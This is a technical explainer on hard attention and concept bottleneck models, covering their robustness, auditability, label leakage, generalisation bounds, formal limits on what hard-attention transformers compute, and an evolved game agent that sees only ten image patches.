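# Hard attention and concept bottlenecks: effects on robustness, auditability and capability

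## What a hard attention bottleneck is and what is claimed for it

In a neural network, a bottleneck is a stage that all information is meant to pass through and that limits either how much information passes or what kind. A hard attention bottleneck keeps a few elements of the input, such as patches of an image or words of a text, and passes nothing from the rest. A concept bottleneck requires the model to first fill in a list of named properties ("bone spur: yes") and then use only that list to reach its output.

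Researchers build hard attention and concept bottlenecks for much the same reasons. An ordinary network mixes its whole input through millions or billions of learned numbers, so it is hard to tell which part of the input determined a given output, and irrelevant parts can change it. A bottleneck is meant to reduce both problems, though it probably also makes the model somewhat less capable.

### From soft to hard attention

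Attention is a common way for a network to set how much each element of the input contributes to the next step. A small part of the network gives every element a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of element i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all elements j

The weights add up to one, and the next stage receives the elements blended in those proportions. Take an image of four patches, with a single brightness number for each:

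| Patch | Brightness | Score | Softmax weight | Weight under top-2 selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 0.087 | 0 |
| D | 40 | −1 | 0.032 | 0 |

The softmax blend comes to about 15.1. Top-k selection starts from the same scores, keeps only the k highest (here two) and rescales their weights to add up to one, which gives 12.7. If a passing headlight raises the brightness of patch D from 40 to 400 and the scores stay the same, the softmax output rises to 26.6, although D has only 3% of the weight, while the top-2 output stays at 12.7.

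A lower score for D would shrink the effect without removing it, because the exponential of any number is above zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) names this as a limitation of softmax and offers a substitute, sparsemax, that produces exact zeros. On the four scores above, sparsemax puts the entire weight on A. In *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention*, Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues note that irrelevant background can affect the output under soft attention, because every part of the input gets some weight. Computing soft attention and then showing an inspector only the largest weights does not solve the problem. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) class that as a filter applied to the explanation, since the model still used every word.

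D's score depends on its content, and a headlight there may well raise it. If the score rises from −1 to 3, the top two patches are D and A, and D gets a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.64 under softmax. Hard selection therefore either removes a distractor completely or gives it more weight than softmax would. The outcome depends on the selector, the part of the model that scores the elements and chooses which to keep, and the selector normally receives the whole input.

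### Three families of model

The simplest family selects pieces of an image:

> whole image → selector scores every patch → k best patches → controller or classifier → action or label

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) evolved a game-playing agent whose controller receives only the positions of 10 of the 529 patches in each video frame. A follow-up, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), replaces the square patches with object-like regions.

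*LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues, 2026) uses patch selection to save computation in image recognition. A selector works from a low-resolution copy of the image and picks which full-resolution patches a larger network will process. For context, the larger network also receives a few summary vectors computed from the low-resolution copy. These vectors are a side channel, a path from input to output that skips the bottleneck, so a picture of the chosen patches omits some of the information the network used to label the image.

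Concept bottleneck models form the next family:

> image → concept predictor → list of named concepts → label predictor → label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name and basic form, f(g(x)). In one example, x is a knee X-ray, g predicts ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f computes the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone. This structure allows an intervention, in which a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact overwrites that value and f recomputes the severity. In a simulation using correct values from the dataset, fixing two of the ten findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. An intervention changes a value inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

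A model can pass each concept on as a yes/no value (a hard concept) or as a continuous score (a soft concept). A score of 0.83 can hold more information than a "yes", and f may learn to use it. This is called leakage, because the concept carries more than its stated meaning. Koh and colleagues trained g and f independently, one after the other, or jointly, and joint training lets the final task alter the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists hard concepts and separate training among the proposed remedies for leakage.

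The remaining family prunes attention inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In each layer of a transformer, attention links every word to other words:

> words → yes/no gate on every link → open links carry information → the same again in the next layer → prediction of the next word

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues closed all but about 0.2% to 0.4% of the attention links in existing language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, counts such training among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. "Bottleneck" is a looser description here than elsewhere, because a word blocked at one link can still reach the output through other links and later layers. The method is meant to produce a wiring diagram short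 enough to read, but it doesn't guarantee that any given word has been excluded.

### Why hard selection is difficult to train

Networks normally learn from gradients. Training computes how a tiny change in each internal number would change the error, then shifts each number in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work for a hard choice. If the score of patch C in the table rises from 0 to 0.1, the top two are still A and B, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the score rises past 1, the output jumps. The gradient never indicates that C would have been useful. *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (2015) likewise says that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, gives no information on how to improve a discrete choice of where to look.

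One remedy is to sample selections and reward the ones that work well. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built soft and hard versions of an image-captioning network. The hard version treats the attention weights as probabilities and draws one image location at random for each word, and training makes draws that led to better captions more likely. The learning signal is noisy, and *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) gives this as a main reason hard attention is difficult to train. Rammohan and colleagues still use the approach, and reduce the noise by drawing several selections for the same image and rewarding each one relative to the group's average.

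Tang and colleagues trained their agent by evolution, which needs no gradients. They generated many variants of the agent, scored each on whole games and moved towards the better ones. This was practical because the agent has fewer than 4,000 adjustable numbers. Draye and colleagues used relaxed random gates, which give every link a trainable probability of being open and, during training, replace the random draw with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. For images, Malinowski and colleagues simply keep the cells whose internal feature vectors have the largest magnitude, because they found that magnitude tends to track relevance.

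Imposing top-k selection on an already trained model does not avoid the problem, at least for language models, where Draye and colleagues report that it breaks performance. The choice of remedy also complicates comparisons. Tang and colleagues compare their evolved agent, which has 3,667 parameters, with a conventionally trained one that has about 446,000, so the two differ in size and training method as well as in the bottleneck.

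### The claims, and what would test them

The boldest claim is that distractors cannot affect the output if the bottleneck does not pass them on. Tang and colleagues argue that their agent copes with altered surroundings because it attends only to what the task needs. By construction, the content of a dropped patch cannot reach the output as long as the selection stays fixed, but only experiments can show whether it does stay fixed. The claim would be well supported if new distractors left both the selection and the score unchanged while the same model with soft attention got worse. It would be weakened if distractors were selected, or if the soft-attention version coped equally well. An unchanged score alone is weak support, because some distractors don't lower any model's score.

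Advocates also say that an inspector has less to read, since ten patches or ten findings fit on a screen. A faithful explanation reports what determined the output, and Treviso and Martins repeat the argument that hard attention gives more faithful explanations "by construction". But an inspector who sees a short list of inputs still doesn't know how the model used them. Malinowski and colleagues show a case where their network selected the wrong part of a tennis scene but answered the question correctly by chance.

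To test auditability, Treviso and Martins give a reader only the selected words and count how often the reader recovers the model's output, whether or not that output was right. A higher rate than with other explanations would support the auditability claim, and an equal or lower rate would undermine it. In many of their experiments the reader was a simple classifier, so those results do not establish how well people can recover the output.

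Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that claims about the interpretability of concept models can't be tested until "interpretability" is defined. Researchers use three measurable proxies for it: the accuracy of the final label, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether the label improves as a person supplies correct concepts. Only the third tests whether the model uses its concepts as an expert would, and models can fail it. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model to strongly favour predicting the grade (the label) over the findings (the concepts), replacing its predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased its error on the grade.

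As for the claim that the cost in capability is small, the numbers vary a good deal with the task:

| Source | Task | Without the bottleneck | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malinowski and colleagues | Questions about images, 16 of 100 cells kept | 27.96% correct | 26.99% correct |
| Rammohan and colleagues | ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), 10% of patches kept | 88.0% correct | 81.7% correct |
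| Koh and colleagues | Severity of knee arthritis | error 0.441 | error 0.418 (joint training) |
| Koh and colleagues | Bird species | 17.5% wrong | 19.9% wrong (joint training), 24.0% (independent training) |

The one-point loss in the top row is from a low baseline, since all of those models answered fewer than 30% of questions correctly. The ImageNet result amounts to about 50% more errors. Selection reduces accuracy much less when the evidence fills a tiny part of a large image, as with traffic signs, and Rammohan and colleagues report keeping accuracy with as little as 0.2% of the input.

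Concept models depend in a similar way on their list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that if the list lacks "scales", a model confined to it may be unable to recognise reptiles. The list must therefore satisfy concept completeness, which means that the named concepts contain all the information about the task that the input does. Real datasets seldom meet this condition. The fairest test of how much a bottleneck reduces capability compares two models that differ only in the bottleneck, on both easy and hard tasks. It would count against the claim if the gap between the models widened with difficulty, or if it closed only when the designers added a side channel.

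### Three meanings of robustness

Papers on these models use "robust" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The mildest test changes the background to an unfamiliar one that nothing in training had tied to a right answer. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added distractions ("variations in the input that are irrelevant for the task") to simulated robot-control tasks. These were new backgrounds, new colours and a moving camera. The best agents trained on plain scenes lost half their score when an unfamiliar video made up less than a tenth of the background blend, though they tolerated fairly large changes of colour. Patch selection aims most directly at the problem of unfamiliar backgrounds.

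Misleading correlations are harder to deal with, because the irrelevant feature did predict the answer during training. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene, then shuffled which scenes went with which species for the test. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and a concept bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. They attribute the difference to several species sharing a concept such as wing colour, so that each concept appeared against many backgrounds. They would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. A patch selector has no comparable protection, because training rewards it for selecting the background if the background predicts the species.

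*OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguished these two cases as diversity shift and correlation shift, and found that most methods for coping with changed data do not handle both equally well. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction.

In a deliberate attack, someone computes a small change to the input, often invisible to people, to make the model fail. A hard selector gives the attacker an extra target, the ranking of the scores. In the four-patch example, the scores of B and C differ by 1, and a change that closes this gap swaps one whole patch for the other.

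Training an image classifier to withstand attacks can make it rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found this when they compared twenty such classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks. Their analysis of a simple linear model suggests that this happens because a model that uses the background as well as the relevant features forces an attacker to spread the same effort over more features. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show in theory and on synthetic data that training on attacked examples can reduce reliance on a misleading feature, provided that feature is moderately correlated with the label in the training data or the relevant feature is easy to learn.

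## What can be proved about information flow and computing power

Some claims about bottlenecks can be proved from the structure of a model, whatever its training data. The proofs are exact, but each depends on conditions that a trained model may not meet. The most important conditions concern the selector.

### When a distractor cannot change the output

Suppose a selector picks some patches of an image. Let z stand for everything that passes the bottleneck: which patches the selector picked, their content, and any weights attached to them. The rest of the model computes

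output = f(z)

If a distractor outside the selected patches changes, and the selector still picks the same patches with the same weights, then z and f(z) stay the same. This holds however complicated f is and however strange the distractor looks. The argument doesn't apply to soft attention, where every patch contributes to z.

The weak point is the assumption that the selection stays the same. With top-k selection, this holds if the scores change little enough. In the four-patch example, the scores of B and C differ by 1, so A and B remain the top two as long as the distractor moves each score by less than 0.5. But nothing in the architecture keeps the changes that small. If the selector compares patches with one another, a headlight in patch D can lower B's score enough for C to replace it, even if D's own score doesn't rise. The distractor then changes the output without being selected,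 and a picture of the selected patches doesn't show the cause.

A hard bottleneck therefore moves the robustness problem into the selector. This may still be a gain, since ranking patches reliably could be easier than doing the whole task reliably, but the proof doesn't establish that. The condition is stricter for agents because it has to hold on every frame. If a distractor had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the selection on each frame, the selection would stay unaffected throughout only about 37% of 1,000-frame episodes.

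### How a selection can contain the answer

The choice of patches carries information beyond what the patches contain. Choosing one patch out of 16 can convey 4 bits, and choosing 10 out of 529, as Tang and colleagues' agent does, can convey about 69 bits per frame.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that training can reward a selector for using this route. They studied explanation methods with the same structure as a patch-selecting model. A selector picks a few features of the input, and a predictor computes the label from them. The two are trained together, and training rewards correct labels and penalizes each selected feature. The predictor receives a "masked" marker in place of each unselected feature, so it can tell which positions the selector chose.

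Suppose that the input fully determines the label, and that there are no more classes than features. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best-scoring solution then selects at most one feature per input:

1. To name one of K classes, the predictor needs log₂ K bits.
2. A selection of at most one feature out of D can take D + 1 forms (one for each feature, plus the empty selection), which is more than K.
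3. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the class itself and reserve a different feature for each class.
4. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class. Accuracy is then perfect, and any solution that selects more features pays a higher penalty for no gain.

Take handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and number the 784 pixels from 0 in the top-left corner. For class c, the selector picks pixel number c:

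> image of a 7 → selector classifies it as a 7 → pixel number 7 passes → predictor reads the position → "7"

Pixel 7 is in the top row, where these images are normally blank, and the predictor ignores its value. An inspector sees one black pixel and a correct answer. Choosing at most one pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The unselected pixels determine the answer, even though none of their values pass through the bottleneck.

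This proof describes the best possible score, which training might never reach, so Jethani and colleagues tested existing methods on the MNIST digits. One way to check a selector is to train a new model on the selected features and measure its performance. *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains that this check can give a high score to a selector that encodes the label in the positions of the removed features, because the new model also learns the code. The reader test of Treviso and Martins could have the same weakness when the reader is a classifier trained on the explanations.

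Jethani and colleagues' check, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels removed. Because the removal is random, the pattern of missing pixels contains no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to learn from pixel values. They used the same idea to build a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from random selections. BASE-X, a control, is trained like REAL-X except that its selector and predictor learn together. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods.

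| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel selected | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X came close to the theoretical extreme, since guessing would get about 10% right. The 11.4% may overstate the problem somewhat, because the evaluator's training images had about 392 visible pixels and almost never just one. But the conclusion about L2X hardly depends on that figure, because the value of a single pixel can't identify a handwritten digit 96% of the time. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is more informative, because it points to joint training as the cause.

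The pattern recurred on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing gets about half right. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

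Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training can hide a feature whose only role is to decide which other features matter. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and doctors measure troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level means that they should look at heart scans, while a normal level means that a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The explanation looks sensible but omits a value that mattered for every patient. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X selected it every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

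### Label leakage, feature leakage and a remedy

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the problem into two definitions. A selector has label leakage if knowing that this selector made the choice changes the probability of a label, beyond what the selected values already reveal. It has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probability of the values it left out. In symbols, with S for the selected features and x_S for their values, a selector without label leakage satisfies

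p(label | x_S) = p(label | x_S, and the selector chose S)

Their smallest example has two independent yes/no features and a label that is their sum:

| Features (x₁, x₂) | What the selector passes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

If you learn only that x₁ is 1, labels 1 and 2 are equally likely, but if you also know the selector's rule, you can be certain that x₂ is 1 and the label is 2. The model is always right, although it passes fewer than half of the features.

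Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in it. For a selector without randomness, this is also the condition that the robustness proof was missing. If the choice depends only on the chosen patches, changing other patches can't alter the choice or the output. Ordinary top-k selection doesn't meet this condition. In the four-patch example, A and B are selected only because D's score is low, so their selection reveals information about D.

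Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a remedy called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which reveals a feature's value to the selector only after the selector has picked that feature. The selector starts with a fully masked input and picks a first feature. It uses that feature's value to pick the next one, and continues until it decides to stop. It can't take back a choice. This gives a strong guarantee against leakage, but the selector has to make its first pick without any information about the input, so it must start in the same place, or draw from the same set of places, every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that some limitation of this kind is unavoidable. If all combinations of feature values can occur, a selector that picks a single feature without leakage has to ignore the input. A patch selector that goes straight to a small traffic sign in a large photograph therefore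 can't be free of leakage.

In a toy problem with ten yes/no features, one can compute the best accuracy that any leak-free selector could reach with a given number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit, which is possible only with leakage. REAL-X leaked even though Jethani and colleagues designed it to prevent encoding. Its predictor can't learn a private code, but its selector still receives every feature and can probably search for a set of real values that leads the predictor to the desired label.

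*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a similar trick works against EVAL-X. One of its methods searches a text for words that make the evaluator output a chosen label. Another picks words that are statistically typical of the label. On film reviews, ten such words gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the level at which the benchmark would flag encoding. A selector that had already classified a mixed review as negative could likewise pass on only its harshest words. A good EVAL-X score therefore doesn't rule out encoding, though a poor one is good evidence of it.

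Leakage may also harm accuracy on new data. On six artificial datasets with separate test examples, SUWR had the best or joint-best ranking accuracy of the selection methods compared. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a model more ways to memorise its training set. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment didn't isolate leakage as the cause.

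### How much a concept layer can carry

In a concept bottleneck model, the message consists of concept values. A layer of 22 yes/no concepts has 2²² possible messages, about 4.2 million, so it can carry up to 22 bits. Naming one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so eight yes/no values would be enough to give every species its own number. The size of the layer therefore does almost nothing to stop a model from passing the answer through it. The restriction comes from requiring each value to mean what its name says.

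With continuous scores, a single concept can be enough to encode the species. Suppose that any score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The range from 0.5 to 1 can hold 200 bands, each 0.0025 wide, and a network could use one band for each species. An inspector who checks only whether the concept is correctly on or off would find no errors. This is a constructed example, and how far trained models do this has to be measured.

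If the concepts do keep their meaning, they may carry far less than their capacity. Koh and colleagues built their bird task from a dataset with 312 yes/no attributes for each photograph. The annotators weren't bird experts and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority value for that species. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. With labels like these, the correct concepts depend only on the species, and two species with the same pattern are indistinguishable. If the species are equally common, the best possible accuracy from correct yes/no concepts is

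number of different concept patterns / number of species

If 200 species had only 100 different concept patterns between them, no label predictor could classify more than half of the birds correctly, however many bits the layer could hold.

Espinosa Zarlenga expresses concept completeness in the same terms. A set of concepts C is complete if the mutual information I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. This is the average number of bits that the image X still reveals about the label Y once the concepts are known. In a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, one model's label predictor was trained on the correct concepts, and so had no training on any hidden code. That model named 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabelled values reached 73.3%. Both had at least 22 bits available, nearly three times what is needed to specify the species.

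The choice of concepts may matter more than their number. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders concepts so that the most informative and least redundant come first. Under a protocol meant to exclude leakage, the first 16 concepts gave 72.1% accuracy on the bird dataset and all 112 gave 73.8%. This suggests that a short list of well-chosen concepts can be nearly complete, though the results aren't directly comparable with Espinosa Zarlenga's because the training set-up differs.

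### Why random concepts can work

Many newer concept models use CLIP instead of human annotation. CLIP is a network that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers (512 in the version discussed here), so that matching images and phrases get similar lists. The model scores a concept such as "pointed ears" by the similarity between the phrase's list and the image's list, and a linear layer computes the label from the scores.

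Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, analyse what happens when the phrases have nothing to do with the task. Their proposition is that once the number of random concepts is on the order of the number of values in the image's list, the classes remain separable with high probability. The case of exactly 512 concepts needs only basic algebra. Let z be the image's list and C a matrix with one random concept in each row. The scores are

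s = Cz

Random rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so C has an inverse and z = C⁻¹s. If a linear classifier computes wz from the image's list z, another can compute the same value from the scores s, as (wC⁻¹)s. The concept layer therefore changes the coordinates but removes no information from the list, whatever the concepts are named.

Wang and Paschke's alternative arranges the classes in a tree. The model might first separate animals from vehicles, then domesticated animals from wild ones. Each node (branching point) has its own concepts and weights. Wang and Paschke argue informally that each node needs its own full set of random concepts to separate its branches, so a tree with m nodes needs about m times as many concepts as a flat layer. To test this, they made concepts by randomly combining dictionary words and classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten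 classes. A linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP values gets 94.6%.

| Random concepts in total | Flat layer | Tree with four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

When Wang and Paschke gave each of the four nodes as many random concepts as the flat layer had in total, the two models performed about equally well, as the argument predicts. The requirement of about 512 concepts is loose, though, because 64 brought the flat layer within five points of the direct classifier. Fewer concepts are enough when the classes are far apart.

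The comparison with meaningful concepts matters more for auditing. With 60 concepts, replacing meaningful phrases with random ones lowered the accuracy of flat models by about 2 points and that of the tree by about 15. The flat models' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they use the concepts for their meaning. On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts, a flat layer of random phrases reached 72.8%, almost the same as the direct classifier's 73.0%. The tree lost only about 3 points there with random phrases, so it protects less against this problem as the number of concepts grows.

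A tree also doesn't guarantee that the model relies on meaningful concepts that are present in the image. Wang and Paschke's model correctly recognised the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", but one concept it relied on near the top of the tree was "child-sized cleaning tool". They suspect that the word "clean" in the class name was responsible.

### Does a narrow bottleneck generalise better?

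Another argument for bottlenecks is that a model which retains little about each input is less able to memorise accidental patterns in its training set. The information bottleneck principle formalises this as finding a message Z with high I(Z; Y), so that Z contains much information about the label Y, and low I(Z; X), so that it contains little else about the input X.

A simple bound shows why this could help. Suppose the bottleneck can send M different messages and there are K labels. A label predictor is then just a table that assigns a label to each message, and there are K^M such tables. With n independent training examples, standard probability theory (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the tables at once) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

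error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((M ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With two labels, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is about 3.5 percentage points for five yes/no concepts, which allow 32 messages. It rises to about 19 points for ten concepts, which allow 1,024 messages, and exceeds 100 points for 22 concepts, making the bound useless. Restricting the label predictor to simple functions, or counting only the messages that occur often, can give better bounds for wide layers.

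The calculation also requires the bottleneck to be fixed before the training examples come in. If the selector or concept predictor learns from the same examples, the calculation must account for its flexibility too. A large enough network could memorise the label of every training image and send it through a one-bit bottleneck, so a narrow bottleneck doesn't by itself prevent overfitting.

The bound covers only new samples from the same environment, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suppose a bottleneck passes one bit, which records whether a bird's background is water or land. If 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the error is 5%, and with 10,000 examples the bound adds only about 1.5 points. If the backgrounds are then reversed, so that 95% of the waterbirds are on land and 95% of the landbirds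 are on water, the error rises to 95%, because the bottleneck, though as narrow as possible, passes information about the background instead of the bird.

To cover a change of environment, a bound needs a term for how much the environment changed:

error in new environment ≤ error in old environment + distance between the two distributions of (message, label)

The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the bird example it is 0.9, which accounts for the entire rise in error. A bottleneck can't make this distance larger than it is for the full images, and a good one makes it much smaller. If new backgrounds leave the messages and their relation to the labels unchanged, the distance is zero and the error stays the same. This again depends on the selector or the concept predictor, and compression alone doesn't guarantee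 it.

### What hard attention does to computing power

Bottlenecks also limit what a model can compute. Theorists study this for transformers by asking which formal languages (sets of strings) a transformer can recognise, meaning that it answers "yes" for exactly the strings in the set, at every length. In the strictest version of hard attention, each attention head (a unit that fetches information from other positions) fetches from exactly one position.

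A hard-attention transformer of fixed size cannot solve MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the symbols in a string of zeros and ones are ones, on long strings. Soft attention can compute the fraction of ones in a single step by weighting all positions equally, and the next stage compares that fraction with one half. A hard-attention head reads from a single position. With H heads, each layer lets a position combine its own state with H others, so after L layers the answer draws on the content of at most (H + 1)^L symbols. For four heads and four layers, this is 625 symbols, however long the string.

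This count isn't yet a proof, because the choice of those symbols can depend on all the others, just as a selection can encode a digit. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how Hahn handled this problem in 2020 for two related tasks, deciding whether the number of ones is odd (PARITY) and whether a string of brackets is balanced (DYCK-1). Hahn's method, called random restriction, fixes some symbols so that they determine what the heads select. Some of the remaining symbols then no longer affect the output, so flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer.

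Hao, Angluin and Frank extended the result in 2022 by proving that everything such transformers can recognise lies in AC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) concludes that these transformers therefore cannot recognise PARITY or MAJORITY. Hard attention protects an output from distractors by ignoring the symbols it does not select, but every symbol in a MAJORITY input counts towards the answer.

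Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, found exactly which languages one hard-attention variant can recognise. In this variant, each position can attend only to positions on one side of it, never to itself, and the model has no separate position signal. It recognises the star-free languages, whose rules can depend on the order of symbols in a string ("every a comes before every b") but not on counting in cycles, as PARITY does. Adding position signals or more layers lets these transformers recognise more languages. If a head averages all the positions that tie for the top score, the transformer can also recognise PARITY and DYCK-1, according to *Unique Hard Attention*.

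### From the theorems to trained models

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of this kind with what small transformers with ordinary soft attention learned on 19 tasks. The transformers learned MAJORITY, and some that trained on strings of up to 32 symbols still solved it on strings of 256. Theories that assume hard attention had predicted failure. This is evidence against using those theories to describe ordinary transformers, but it doesn't show that a model with hard attention could do the task.

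The transformers failed at PARITY, as the hard-attention theories predict, but apparently not for the reason those theories give. Even on strings of eight symbols, their accuracy on the training examples was only 50% to 59%, so training never found a solution, though solutions exist for soft attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites constructions that compute PARITY with a fixed number of layers, given suitable position signals. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success, since a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

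The assumptions behind the hard-attention theorems differ from trained models in several ways:

| In the proofs | In trained models |
|---|---|
| One model handles strings of every length | Inputs have a maximum length, and an image often has a fixed number of patches |
| Each head passes one position | Most language models use soft attention; patch selectors pass several patches, sometimes a fixed share of the image |
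| The answer comes from a single pass | Reasoning models write out intermediate steps |
| Theorists may choose any weights | Training has to find the weights |

With enough intermediate steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. Altabaa and colleagues tested five large language models with reasoning switched off, and none solved MAJORITY on strings of 128 symbols. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length.

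Soft attention's advantage on MAJORITY holds at every length only if numerical precision increases with the length of the string. With a fixed number of digits, as in real hardware, soft-attention transformers also fall within AC⁰, although this need not matter at practical lengths. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), relating such formal results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

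The theorems also assume that the scores deciding a selection come from states already limited by hard attention. Patch-selecting models can break this assumption, because the selector can be a complete network with soft attention over the whole image. Such a selector could solve MAJORITY on its own and encode the answer by selecting the left patch for "yes" and the right patch for "no". The limit on computing power would then not apply, and an inspector could learn nothing from the selected patches about how the model reached the answer.

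## An evolved agent that sees ten image patches

Tang and colleagues built an agent whose controller receives only the positions of ten patches per frame, and no pixels. All of the controller's information about the scene depends on which patches the selector chooses, so the agent is a good test of how much a hard bottleneck depends on its selector.

### From image to action

The agent plays two games. In CarRacing, it steers, accelerates and brakes a car seen from above. Visiting every tile of a randomly generated track earns 1,000 points in total, the agent loses 0.1 points per frame, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 frames. In DoomTakeCover, the agent moves left, moves right or stands still to dodge fireballs, and earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. Researchers count the games as solved when the average over 100 episodes exceeds 900 in CarRacing or 750 in DoomTakeCover.

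Every frame goes through the same steps:

1. The agent shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels. The window has 23 positions in each direction, which gives 23² = 529 overlapping patches. Each patch consists of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values.
2. Two small linear layers turn each patch into a "key" and a "query" of four numbers each. With one patch per row of the matrix X, and with W_k and W_q for the weights of the two layers, the agent computes

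   A = softmax((X W_k)(X W_q)ᵀ / √147)

   Softmax acts on each row of this 529-by-529 table, so each row adds up to one. Row i splits a single vote from patch i among all the patches.
3. Adding up column j gives the votes for patch j, which serve as its importance:

   importance of patch j = A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + A₅₂₉,ⱼ

4. The agent sorts the patches by importance and keeps the top ten.
5. It passes on the row and column of each kept patch's centre, scaled to between 0 and 1. These 20 numbers go to the controller, a recurrent network (one with memory from frame to frame) of 16 units, which outputs the action.

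The key and query layers have 592 adjustable numbers each and the controller has 2,483, which makes 3,667 in total.

The selection is hard but the voting is soft, because every patch affects the vote totals. There are always 529 votes, so a distractor that gains votes takes them from other patches, and it may not take them evenly. Here is an invented case with two voters and three candidates, where the agent keeps only the winner:

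| | Patch P | Patch Q | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, before | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| Voter 2, before | 0.45 | 0.55 | about 0 |
| Total, before | **1.05** | 0.95 | about 0 |
| Voter 1, after | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Voter 2, after | 0.45 | 0.55 | about 0 |
| Total, after | 0.69 | **0.71** | 0.60 |

The distractor comes last, yet the winner changes from P to Q, and nothing in this agent's design rules that out.

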